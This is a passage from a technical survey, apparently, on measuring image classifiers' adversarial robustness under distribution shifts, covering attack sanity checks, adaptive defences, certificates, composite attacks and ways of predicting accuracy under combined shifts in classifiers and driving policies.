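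Testers can check an attack by running it with a very large ε. At ε = 128/255 with p = ∞, the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, so with three equally common labels robust accuracy can't exceed one third. At ε = 255/255 the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so true robust accuracy is zero for a classifier that ever returns more than one label. If measured robust accuracy is well above these limits, the attack has failed. Testers should run this check in every shell, because an attack that works on clear pictures can fail on foggy ones.

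Robust accuracy that rises with k is another warning sign, but a less conclusive one, because the saturation results show that some changes can make pictures harder to attack. A tester who sees a rise should try more steps, new random starting points and a black-box attack. If the carried-over perturbation δ₀ does more damage than the new attack on the shifted picture, the new attack is certainly too weak.

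AutoAttack has built-in warnings for when it may be overestimating a defence's robustness. For the RobustBench ranking, Croce and colleagues invite outside testers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack gives such a warning.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mainly uses two simpler gradient attacks, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Two of its training set-ups seemed to improve robustness under the simpler attacks but not under AutoAttack. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the simpler attacks overstate robustness. When every model scores near zero, it is better to lower ε than to weaken the attack, and a robustness–perturbation curve already includes the lower values of ε.

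### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences alter the image or the network during classification. They are attractive under shift because a network that adapts to fog might recover some of the accuracy it lost, but their robustness is easy to overestimate. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10 and found that all nine had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The table shows five of these, all at ε = 8/255 except the second, which is at 2/255.

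| What the defence does | Originally reported | Re-measured | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Cleans the picture with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
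| Cleans the picture with help from other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Four of the nine defences weakened an already robust network. Standard attacks work poorly against these defences because gradients can vanish or explode over many adaptation steps, and random steps make each gradient unreliable.

The first defence in the table shows how an evaluation can overstate robustness without anyone noticing. Its designers had also attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack and passed the resulting pictures to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no successful change, so most of these pictures were unaltered. Robust accuracy appeared to be 60.9% in this test, but was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred pictures that a different attack had pushed as far as it could towards misclassification. A tester who applies AutoAttack's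 perturbations from daylight pictures to night ones would overestimate robustness for the same reason.

A defence that adapts to each batch may do well on a batch of 50 foggy pictures but badly on a batch that mixes fog, night and rain. The tester should fix the composition of the batches, reset the defence between conditions, and state whether the attacker controls one picture in a batch or all of them. The attack must target the complete defence, including its adaptation steps. Plotting the unadapted network's curve beside the defended network's curve shows whether the adaptation helps at any k.

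### Experiments that attack under shift

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains and attacked them in a domain absent from training. In one dataset, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In another, CAMELYON17, they are the hospitals that supplied tissue images for tumour detection.

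The networks in the table were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output under attack, and then attacked with AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. Each survival rate is a ratio of averages that Alhamoud and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Training domains: unattacked, attacked | Survival rate | Unseen domain: unattacked, attacked | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
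| PACS | 91%, 80% | 88% | 72%, 58% | 80% |
| OfficeHome | 69%, 55% | 79% | 48%, 36% | 74% |
| VLCS | 79%, 63% | 80% | 69%, 53% | 76% |
| TerraIncognita | 70%, 59% | 84% | 25%, 5% | 22% |
| CAMELYON17 | 94%, 86% | 92% | 90%, 68% | 75% |

On the first three datasets, much of the robustness carries over, and most of the lost robust accuracy comes from the shift rather than from a more effective attack. On TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different locations, most of the robustness does not carry over. The hospital result is the most worrying because robust accuracy drops by 18 points while unattacked accuracy drops by only three, so a hospital that checked only unattacked accuracy would see almost nothing wrong.

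In these experiments, the training method that gave more robustness in the training domains also gave more in the unseen domain. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked images in both. Repeating the experiments on the first four datasets at ε = 4/255 gave similar trends, but the networks were retrained for that limit, so the two sets of figures don't show how a single network's robustness changes with perturbation size. We also can't assign a k to the unseen domains, because a sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture and background, and the datasets don't list those factors separately.

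Online platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures, which is another everyday shift. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated pictures. They report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random real one. On clean pictures, one detector had an AUC of 0.997 and misclassified 1% of generated pictures as real. When platform processing was combined with an attack, its AUC fell to 0.938 and it misclassified 36% (95% interval 29% to 42%).

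A second table gives a much larger gap for what appears to be the same test, with an AUC of 0.705 and 78% of generated pictures mistaken for real. It also lists an accuracy of 88.5%, which can't be right for a balanced test set, because missing 78% of the generated pictures would limit accuracy to 61%. The smaller gap is more credible. Budhkar and colleagues don't report results for processing without an attack, so nobody can calculate a survival rate or tell how much of the gap comes from the platform.

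A limited search found no study that runs strong attacks separately at each k. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* varies the number of simultaneous shifts, and unattacked accuracy tends to fall as that number grows. But it counts kinds of shift, such as a broken correlation or an unseen level, rather than shifted factors, and its comparison doesn't include an attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore still largely unmeasured for k > 0.

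### What certificates guarantee under shift

A pixel certificate for a night photograph applies only to that photograph, and the certified label may be wrong. Randomised smoothing gives its radius in the ℓ2 norm, so a tester can't directly compare the result with that of an ℓ∞ attack.

Alhamoud and colleagues certified smoothed networks in unseen domains. On PACS, the average certified radius for pixel changes was about 6% smaller than in the training domains, but in the unseen hospital the drop was about four times as large. Visual similarity predicted the loss poorly. Photographs looked least like the other PACS domains by the measure they used, yet when photographs were the unseen domain, the average radius for sideways movement was larger than in training.

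The drop can be much worse when a misleading correlation breaks. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was strongly linked to the label in training and linked the opposite way in the test. The average certified radius, counting wrong labels as zero, was 0.07, compared with 0.37 for digits without the colour cue. Accuracy was 21% with the cue and 72% without it. Dividing radius by accuracy, as for the survival rate, gives an average radius for correctly labelled digits of about 0.33 with the cue and 0.51 without it. Most of the drop therefore comes from wrong labels, but the certificates for correct labels are weaker too.

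A different kind of certificate covers the shift itself. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, make a random colour change to every picture before classifying it. If w is the average size of a colour shift and σ the spread of the random changes, the shift can alter the randomised classifier's accuracy by at most

erf(w / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. On their scale, doubling the red values before rescaling has size 1. With σ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the bound is about 10 points, so a classifier with 80% accuracy is guaranteed at least 70% after the shift. In another version, which keeps one colour channel at random, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

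This guarantee applies to average accuracy. The predicted label for any single picture may still change, and an attacker can leave most pictures alone and shift a few strongly. The guarantee also assumes that the correct labels stay the same and that the shift consists only of the modelled colour changes. It doesn't cover a pixel attack on top of the colour shift, so we can't use it to fill in the surface where k = 1 and ε is above zero. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

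For shifts without a simple formula, a generative model can supply the set of images on which to certify the classifier. In a benchmark from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the task is to determine whether a classifier correctly labels every slanted version of a digit that such a model can produce within a stated range. The guarantee doesn't apply to real handwriting that slants in ways the generator can't reproduce.

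## Attacks that change several factors at once

So far, we have assumed that the attacker changes only the pixel values and doesn't choose the condition. But an attacker who uploads a picture can also tint, rotate or darken it first, using whichever combination makes the classifier fail. Accuracy averaged over conditions doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands such an attack.

### Average case and worst case

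Write x(F, s) for picture x after changes to a set F of k factors, with severities s. Let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Then

average(k) = mean over x and F of 1[f(x(F, s)) = y], with s fixed,

worst(k) = mean over x of min over F and s of 1[f(x(F, s)) = y].

Average accuracy is a suitable measure when customers photograph whatever is in front of them, but worst-case accuracy is more suitable when someone can edit the image file and would gain from a wrong label.

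In the second formula the minimum is inside the mean, so the attacker makes a new choice for every picture. This is harsher than finding the one condition with the lowest accuracy. Suppose there are ten pairs of factors, and each picture fails under exactly one pair, with the failures spread evenly. Accuracy is then 90% under every pair, so the average and the lowest are both 90%, but worst(2) is zero. Wan and Wang's results partly resembled this example, since few tests failed but many questions were affected.

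### A published composite attack

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack built from six components, along with networks trained to resist it. Five of the components each change a factor, and the sixth is an ordinary bounded pixel perturbation.

| Component | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any angle on the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
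| Rotation | Up to 10° either way |
| Brightness | Add −0.2 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Pixel perturbation (p = ∞) | ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

TESTNAV and similar searches try combinations from a fixed list of severities. The composite attack instead uses gradients to adjust each severity continuously.

1. Pick a starting order for the components and a random severity for each.
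2. Apply the first component and improve its severity δ in ten steps. Each step moves δ by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and cuts it back if it leaves the permitted range. For rotation, α is 2.5°.
3. Pass the altered picture to the next component and repeat, until all the components have had their turn. Stop as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
4. If the label is still right, revise the order and begin again, for up to five rounds.

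Six components can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try on every picture. Hsiung and colleagues therefore keep a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each component, where every row and column sums to 1. At each position, the algorithm applies all the components at once, in proportion to their weights, to produce a blended picture. Because the blend changes smoothly with the weights, the algorithm can compute which weights to increase to raise the loss. It increases those weights, then rescales the table so every row and column sums to 1 again. A standard assignment method then converts the table into a single order.

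The step-by-step method chooses each severity before the later components have acted. Adjusting all the severities together worked less well, even though it could reach any combination that the step-by-step method finds. Against a pixel-robust CIFAR-10 network, the joint search fooled the classifier on 72% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 96% for the step-by-step method. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the larger number of variables makes the joint search harder. If the joint search can miss this many failures, the step-by-step search may miss some too, so the robust accuracies below are upper bounds, and a tester should look for the signs of a weak attack here too.

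### Why the order matters

The same two edits at the same severities can produce different pictures depending on their order. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.9, adding 0.2 to the brightness pushes both to the maximum of 1, and reducing the contrast by multiplying by 0.7 then leaves both at 0.7, so the detail is lost. If the contrast change comes first, the values become 0.56 and 0.63, then 0.76 and 0.83, and the detail survives.

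Against a pixel-robust ImageNet network, attacks succeeded more often when the pixel perturbation came last. A contrast change followed by a pixel perturbation succeeded on 58% of correctly labelled pictures, compared with 49% in the reverse order. For hue, the figures were 72% and 65%. A perturbation computed last fits the picture that the classifier receives. This order also makes the threat model easier to state, because a contrast change by a factor of 1.3 applied afterwards would stretch a perturbation of 4/255 to 5.2/255.

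With all six components on CIFAR-10, the pixel-robust network kept 10.8% robust accuracy when the order was random and 3.7% when the algorithm optimised it. A tester who fixes one arbitrary order can therefore overestimate robust accuracy nearly threefold.

### Accuracy as the components accumulate

Hsiung and colleagues compared networks with standard training, networks with ordinary adversarial training on pixel perturbations, and pixel-robust networks trained further on images altered by the composite attack. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet as the attacker adds components.

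| Attacker may change | Standard | Pixel-robust | Composite-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean accuracy) | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| The above, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The above and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| The above and pixels | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

The pixel-robust network does worse than the standard, undefended one until the attacker can change pixels. The pixel-robust network's lower clean accuracy is only part of the reason. With five factors available to the attacker, the survival rate is about 14% for the pixel-robust network, 28% for the standard one and 65% for the composite-trained one.

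The fall is expected because every range includes "no change", so a perfect attack could ignore any extra component and would never do worse for having it. The shape of the fall depends on the order in which the components are added. Hue is by far the most damaging of the five factors. If saturation had been added first, the standard network's second row would have been 72.5% instead of 50.9%, and the curve would have started with a gentle slope.

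These rows follow one path through the possible sets, whereas worst(k) lets the attacker pick any k components. A pixel perturbation alone reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero, the pixel-robust network's to 33.5% and the composite-trained network's to 25.2%. The pixel-robust network therefore appears to be ahead of the composite-trained one when the attacker chooses one component, but it is behind by 2.8% to 11.8% when the attacker uses all six. The clean accuracies of these two networks differ by little more than two points.

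The CIFAR-10 results show the same reversal.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Clean | Pixels only | Five factors | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-robust | 87.0% | 53.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Composite-trained | 82.1% | 46.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Composite training lowers clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, compared with standard training. Most of this drop comes from making the networks robust to pixel attacks, because the composite-trained networks are only about five points below the pixel-robust ones on CIFAR-10 and two points below on ImageNet. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, composite training gave higher clean accuracy than a pixel-robust network had, 93.6% against 90.3%. Composite-trained networks are also less resistant to pixel attacks than pixel-robust ones. Under AutoAttack, their robust accuracy was 41.9%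 instead of 49.2% on CIFAR-10, and 20.9% instead of 28.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet run took about three days on 64 GPUs.

The composite-trained network was trained on the same six components, over the same ranges. Tinted and rotated pictures are in its training support, so by the counting rule its k is 0 in every row of the ImageNet table. Its flatter curve shows that training on combined changes helps against those changes, but gives no evidence about changes outside its training, such as fog.

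Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench by AutoAttack and by the composite attack. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36 when the composite attack's components came in random order and 0.38 when the order was optimised. They conclude that pixel-only rankings are incomplete. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because with ten networks a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with anything from a mild negative relationship to a strong positive one. The rankings from the two versions of the composite attack had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other, so a good part of the disagreement may be noise among networks with similar scores.

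### Many single attacks are not one combined attack

A tester can also widen an evaluation by adding more kinds of attack and running them separately. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) does this with ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that the defender may not train on. Its eight core attacks include snow, warping, pixelation, JPEG artefacts and a wood-grain overlay. Gradient steps adjust each attack's parameters, such as the intensity of individual snowflakes, to cause misclassification. Unoptimised versions of the attacks reduce accuracy moderately, much like ordinary corruptions, while optimised ones cause large drops in accuracy. The benchmark's score, UA2, is the unweighted average of accuracy under the eight attacks.

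| Network | Clean | Pixel attack, ε = 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained with p = ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained with p = 2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained with p = ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |

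The last two rows have nearly the same UA2, although one network withstands the pixel attack on 58% of pictures and the other on none. Pixel robustness is evidently not the only way to resist unfamiliar attacks. UA2 is an average, and an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would reduce every network's accuracy to 2.5% or less, as the last column shows.

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, score defences the harsher way, counting a picture as correct only if it withstands every attack in a set. For training, they treat each type of attack as a domain, in the way that other researchers treat hospitals or styles of drawing, and minimise

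average loss over the attack types + β · variance of the loss across them.

The second term penalises a network that does well against one attack and badly against another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against the whole set of attacks rose to 23.5%, from 16.9% for the best earlier method. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rose from 3.4% to 25.9%. Adding the variance term lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.0% to 90.0% on MNIST. The size of the gain depends on which attacks are in the set. Ibrahim and colleagues left out one CIFAR-10 attack because they judged its settings too strong, and no defence scored above 5.3% against it.

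These tests differ in two ways: how many changes a picture receives, and how the results become a score.

| Test | Kinds of change per picture | A picture counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-UA | One | It withstands one attack, with the eight results averaged |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One | It withstands every attack, each run separately |
| Composite attack | Up to six | It withstands the combined search |

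Testing many attacks separately can't replace testing them in combination, as the CIFAR-10 figures roughly show. The pixel-robust network starts at 87.0%. Alone, hue removes 16.2 points, brightness 10.0, rotation 7.5, contrast 7.1 and saturation 2.2. An attacker limited to one of these changes per picture could therefore remove at most 43 points, leaving 44%, and only if no picture were vulnerable to more than one. The combined attack leaves 21.3%, so at least 22 points of the loss come from pictures on which no single attack had worked. Some of that may reflect the combined attack's extra rounds of searching, but single-attack results alone would not have revealed it.

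Later work has mostly added new defences and attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) addresses which type of attack to train on at each step. Earlier methods chose at random or favoured the type that the network currently resisted least. *TaFD* (2026) proposes another defence against mixed types of attack. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) develops attacks by a search in which the number of components can vary. A limited search found no newer experiment that increases the number of components from one to six, so the 2022 figures are still the most direct evidence on how robust accuracy falls as an attacker combines changes.

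Training on combinations can also help when there is no attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes networks that each learn to imitate one natural change, such as bad weather or a loss of contrast. Engineers can chain two of these networks and train a classifier on the output, which is useful because photographs with both changes may be hard to find. Classifiers trained this way improved on the baselines by nearly 25% under two simultaneous changes.

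### Whether the worst case describes anybody

The main objection to composite attacks is that their worst case may not correspond to any real attacker. The algorithm has full access to the network, fine control over six properties of the file and ten gradient steps for each. It may also turn a red bus green, which a person checking uploads would notice. Someone trying to fool a roadside camera has to work with paint and stickers, and cannot apply even the pixel perturbation alone. *PBCAT* (2025), which studies physical attacks against object detectors, notes that researchers generally consider perturbations spread over the whole image physically infeasible.

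Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a dedicated attacker will use the most successful attack available, so accuracy against the whole set of available attacks is the most relevant number. Kaufmann and colleagues give the real example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

The reply holds only when the changes are actually available to the attacker. An advertiser controls the whole file, can test it against the blocker as often as necessary, and doesn't mind an odd tint, so the six-component figure is fair for that case, or perhaps too optimistic. For the roadside camera it is far too pessimistic, and a defence that gave up 16 points of clean accuracy to improve it would be a poor choice.

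A tester can settle this in the threat model, by sorting the factors according to who controls them. Weather, scene and time of day usually belong to circumstance, so they go into the average. Hue, rotation, contrast and pixel values belong to whoever edits the file, so they go into the minimum. If A is the set of edits open to the attacker and x_c is picture x in condition c, the resulting curve is

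R_A(k) = mean over c in S_k and over x of min over a in A of 1[f(a(x_c)) = y].

If A contains only bounded pixel changes, this is the attacked degradation curve from the previous section. Adding other edits to A can only lower the curve. Plotting it for two or three versions of A, each matching a kind of attacker the company expects, shows how much of a defence's robustness depends on assuming that the attacker won't change the colours.

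## Working out how combined shifts add up

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of dry daytime pictures, 70% of night pictures and 60% of rainy ones. On rainy nights, its accuracy might fall by 50 points, 43 points or only 30. If testers could predict the joint loss from the single losses, they could stop at k = 1, which has eight of the 96 conditions in the five-factor grid. To check whether they can, they compare the measured joint accuracy with a prediction, which they can make in several reasonable ways.

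### Three predictions from single shifts

Let a₀ be accuracy in the training condition, a₁ and a₂ the accuracies with only the first or only the second factor shifted, and a₁₂ the accuracy with both shifted. The third prediction uses the log-odds L = ln(a/(1 − a)).

| Assumption | Prediction for two factors | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drops add | a₁₂ = a₁ + a₂ − a₀ | 40% |
| Retained fractions multiply | a₁₂ = a₁·a₂/a₀ | 47% |
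| Effects add on the log-odds scale | L₁₂ = L₁ + L₂ − L₀ | 28% |

The interaction is the measured a₁₂ minus the prediction. If the classifier gets 43% on rainy nights, it does 3 points better than the first prediction, 4 points worse than the second and 15 points better than the third. So a claim that two shifts together are "worse than expected" is incomplete unless it states the scale used for the prediction.

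Each prediction makes a different assumption about how the failures overlap. The drops in accuracy add if night and rain make the model fail on different pictures. The fractions multiply if rain makes the model fail on the same share of the pictures it gets right at night as of those it gets right by day. If rain makes the model fail on every picture that night does, and on some others, accuracy under both shifts is the lower of the two separate accuracies, 60%.

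The log-odds prediction follows from a simple model. A picture's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. If margins follow a logistic distribution with mean μ and scale s, accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−μ/s)) and its log-odds are μ/s. If each shift lowers every margin by a fixed amount, the shifts' effects on the log-odds add up. The model is plausible for shifts that gradually remove evidence from the picture, such as blur and darkness.

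An attack can also be one of the two changes. The defended CIFAR-10 classifier in the first section has a measured accuracy of 43% under shift and attack together. Multiplying predicts 58%, adding drops predicts 53%, and the log-odds predict 30%, so only the log-odds overstate the damage. Multiplying assumes that the survival rate stays constant under shift, which makes it a sensible default for attacked classifiers.

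For more factors, the three predictions become

a₀ − Σ(a₀ − aᵢ), a₀·Π(aᵢ/a₀) and L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀).

The first can fall below zero, and the last breaks down if any accuracy is 0% or 100%. An interaction is also noisier than a single accuracy because, with two factors, it combines four measurements. With 1,000 pictures in each condition and accuracies near 50%, its standard error is about 3 points on the additive scale.

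### When accuracy has nowhere left to fall

With three equally common labels, guessing gives 33% accuracy. Suppose two factors each lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 55% when shifted alone. Adding the two 35-point drops predicts 20% accuracy when both are shifted. But a classifier that can get no information from the shifted inputs would still score 33% by guessing, so it would seem to do 13 points better than expected.

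The same effect flattens accuracy curves. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, one training method's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 94% to 65% when noise increased by one degree, and it stayed at about 14% over the last three degrees. Guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, so more noise could hardly lower the score, even if it destroyed much more information. This example varies severity, but adding factors can also push accuracy close to chance.

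A tester can rescale each accuracy a as (a − g)/(1 − g), where g is the accuracy from guessing, then multiply the rescaled values and convert the product back to an accuracy. In the example with 90% and 55%, this gives a joint prediction of 42%. The classifier that guesses is now 8 points worse than expected. The correction does not apply to attacked accuracy, because an attacker can push it to zero.

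### Driving policies at k = 0 to 3

Mallak and Maalouf tested driving policies without adversarial attacks, measuring performance separately at each k from 0 to 3. Their simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. The tests are closed-loop: the policy's steering determines what the camera sees next, so small mistakes can grow. An episode lasts up to 200 steps at 30 steps a second, just under seven seconds, and succeeds if it isn't terminated early. They ran 100 episodes for each condition.

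The policies in the table were trained on 14 recorded drives, all on dry rural summer days with cars. Some learned from camera images alone. Others used features from BLIP-2, a network pretrained on images and text. Its weights stayed fixed while a small vision transformer (ViT) learned to drive. Two policies received the last 16 images instead of one.

| Policy | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
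| ViT, no pretrained features | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| ViT, 16 pictures | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Recurrent network, 16 pictures | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The ViT without pretrained features loses 37 points at the first change and 14 over the next two. The convolutional network's loss comes almost entirely at the first change. Its score may have reached a floor, since three quite different designs end between 37% and 39%, and a policy that ignored its camera might complete that share of such short episodes. Running a policy with a blank camera would show whether this is so. Another ViT, trained on spring days, scored only 27.7% at k = 3, so any floor must vary with the conditions.

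The 16-picture policies fail about 40% of the time in the conditions they were trained on, so their success rate has less room to fall when the first factor changes. Mallak and Maalouf describe them as more resilient to that change, but at k = 1 both policies still perform worse than the single-picture ViT.

Pretrained features make the largest difference. Features from two other pretrained networks, DINO and CLIP, kept the success rate between 82% and 89% at every k from 1 to 3. BLIP-2 did best overall, but it takes about 2.4 seconds per picture, and a car that receives 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds for each.

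### What the BLIP-2 averages rest on

Success with BLIP-2 rises from 87.6% with two changes to 89.8% with three. Mallak and Maalouf treat such rebounds as evidence that factors interact, but their results for individual conditions suggest another explanation.

| k | Conditions tested | Conditions possible | Average success | Average without dry urban days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 89.0% | 96.1% |
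| 2 | 7 | 24 | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 34 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The policy does worst on dry summer days in town, where its success rate is 60.6% when the other road users are cars (k = 1) and 63.6% when they are animals (k = 2). None of the three conditions at k = 3 is a dry urban day. When these two conditions are left out, average success falls steadily as k grows.

A dry autumn day in town with animals would have k = 3, but it was not tested. If the policy scored 63.6% there too, the average at k = 3 would drop to 83.3% and the rise would disappear. The average represents 34 conditions but is based on only three, so adding one more can change the direction of the curve.

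The same problem affects comparisons between training conditions. A ViT trained on snowy winter days scored 98.0% at k = 1 and 49.1% at k = 2, but the drop may reflect which factors changed rather than how many. Only two of the conditions tested with the BLIP-2 policies are in winter, one with cars and one with animals. If the winter-trained ViT faced the same set, its k = 1 score came only from the condition with animals. It would then have been first tested in another season at k = 2, because dry summer differs from snowy winter in both season and weather.

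### Following one chain

A matched chain avoids this. It starts in a training condition and changes one more factor at each step, leaving the earlier changes in place. For the BLIP-2 policy trained on a single condition, Mallak and Maalouf's results include every combination of town, night and animals, so we can compare measured success with the predictions.

| Changes from a dry rural summer day with cars | k | Success | If drops add | If fractions multiply |
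|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 | 60.6% | | |
| Night | 1 | 92.1% | | |
| Animals | 1 | 97.3% | | |
| Town and night | 2 | 84.8% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Town and animals | 2 | 63.6% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Night and animals | 2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| Town, night and animals | 3 | 86.0% | 50.0% | 54.3% |

Town and night together reduce success much less than either prediction implies. The policy's success rate is 24 points higher in town at night than in town by day. The log-odds scale doesn't help here because success in the training condition is 100%, which makes the odds infinite. Capping success at 99.5% gives a joint prediction of 8%, and capping it at 99.9% gives 2%, so the prediction depends mostly on the cap.

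This policy seems to have a particular weakness on dry urban days. Mallak and Maalouf instead suggest that street lighting restores useful edges at night, but street lamps are unlikely to explain why daytime rain also raises success in town, from 60.6% to 80.7%. Another BLIP-2 policy had dry urban days and rural nights added to its training data. With animals on the road, it succeeded on 87.5% of urban days and 86.8% of urban nights, compared with 63.6% and 86.0% for the original policy. The interaction largely disappeared once the training data included dry urban days, so it depends on the policy and its training data, and a tester can't assume that another model will share it.

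We can also predict the triple from the pairs:

a₁₂₃ = a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₂₃ − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₀.

This gives 84.6%, close to the measured 86.0%. The interaction between town and night accounts for nearly all of the unexpected result at k = 3. That is encouraging for anyone who can test all pairs but not all triples, though the evidence is thin. With 100 episodes per condition, the standard error would be about 7 points for the interaction between town and night, and 10 points for this comparison.

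The drop attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Moving to town lowers performance by 39.4 points if it comes first and by 0.2 points if it comes after night and animals. Three factors have six possible orders, and a tester who reports only one can make almost any factor look harmless. The eight conditions in the block cover all six orders, so averaging over them takes no extra testing. The averages for k = 0 to 3 are 100%, 83.3%, 78.2% and 86.0%. This curve also rises at the end, but here every factor has equal weight at each k, so the rise reflects how the three changes interact in this policy.

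Single and joint effects must also start from the same training condition to be comparable. Mallak and Maalouf call season and time strongly super-additive because going from spring to summer and from day to night together lowers success by 81%. Only policies trained in spring can contribute to that figure, but the 15% drop they quote for season alone is for going from summer to spring. Direction matters, since success falls by 31% from day to night but by 67% from night to day.

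Models being compared should also face the same chains. Mallak and Maalouf trained BLIP-2 policies on one, two or three conditions. On the seven rural daytime conditions that were shifts for all three policies, average success was 98.3%, 97.4% and 97.0%, respectively. On the four urban conditions that were shifts for both the one-condition and three-condition policies, success rose from 78.8% with one training condition to 90.4% with three. The extra data helped only in the urban conditions, a difference that averages over different sets of conditions would blur.

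For an image classifier, the tester should apply every condition in the block to the same source images. Plotting the resulting sequence of robust accuracies for each defence shows whether it loses robustness under the same combinations of shifts as the others.

### When the hardest shift dominates

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* tests image classifiers on a much larger scale, but without attacking them. It covers 26 algorithms and 168 pairs of training and test data. Three pairs come from real-world collections, such as tissue images from different hospitals. The other 165 come from five datasets with labelled attributes, including dSprites and CelebA. Each of these datasets supplies 9 pairs with one shift, 18 with two and 6 with three. A shift is a broken correlation, a rare attribute value or an unseen one, and each shift in a pair affects a different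 attribute.

Accuracy generally fell as shifts were added, but adding a rare or unseen level to the broken correlation, the hardest of the three shifts, barely lowered it further. The broken correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two did together. The hardest shift therefore tends to determine the joint accuracy, as if the other shifts mostly caused errors on pictures that the classifier was already getting wrong.

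The same pattern could also appear if one shift alone had already reduced accuracy to chance. In dSprites, a classifier that had learned only which colour goes with which shape in training would score one third on the evenly mixed test pictures, the same as guessing, so a second shift could not lower its accuracy further. Before concluding that the hardest shift dominates, a tester should check how far accuracy under that shift is above chance.

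The even test distribution also dilutes the effect of each shift. If one colour in three is missing from training, two thirds of the test pictures still have familiar colours. An average drop of 9 points could then mean a drop of 27 points on the pictures with the missing colour. A degradation curve avoids this by separating pictures by k.

Differences in the amount of training data also complicate the comparison by number of shifts. In Shapes3D, the training set had 65 pictures for a broken correlation and 624 for a rare level. The comparison therefore relies mainly on dSprites, which had about 1,090 training pictures for each kind of shift, and CelebA, which had about 225.

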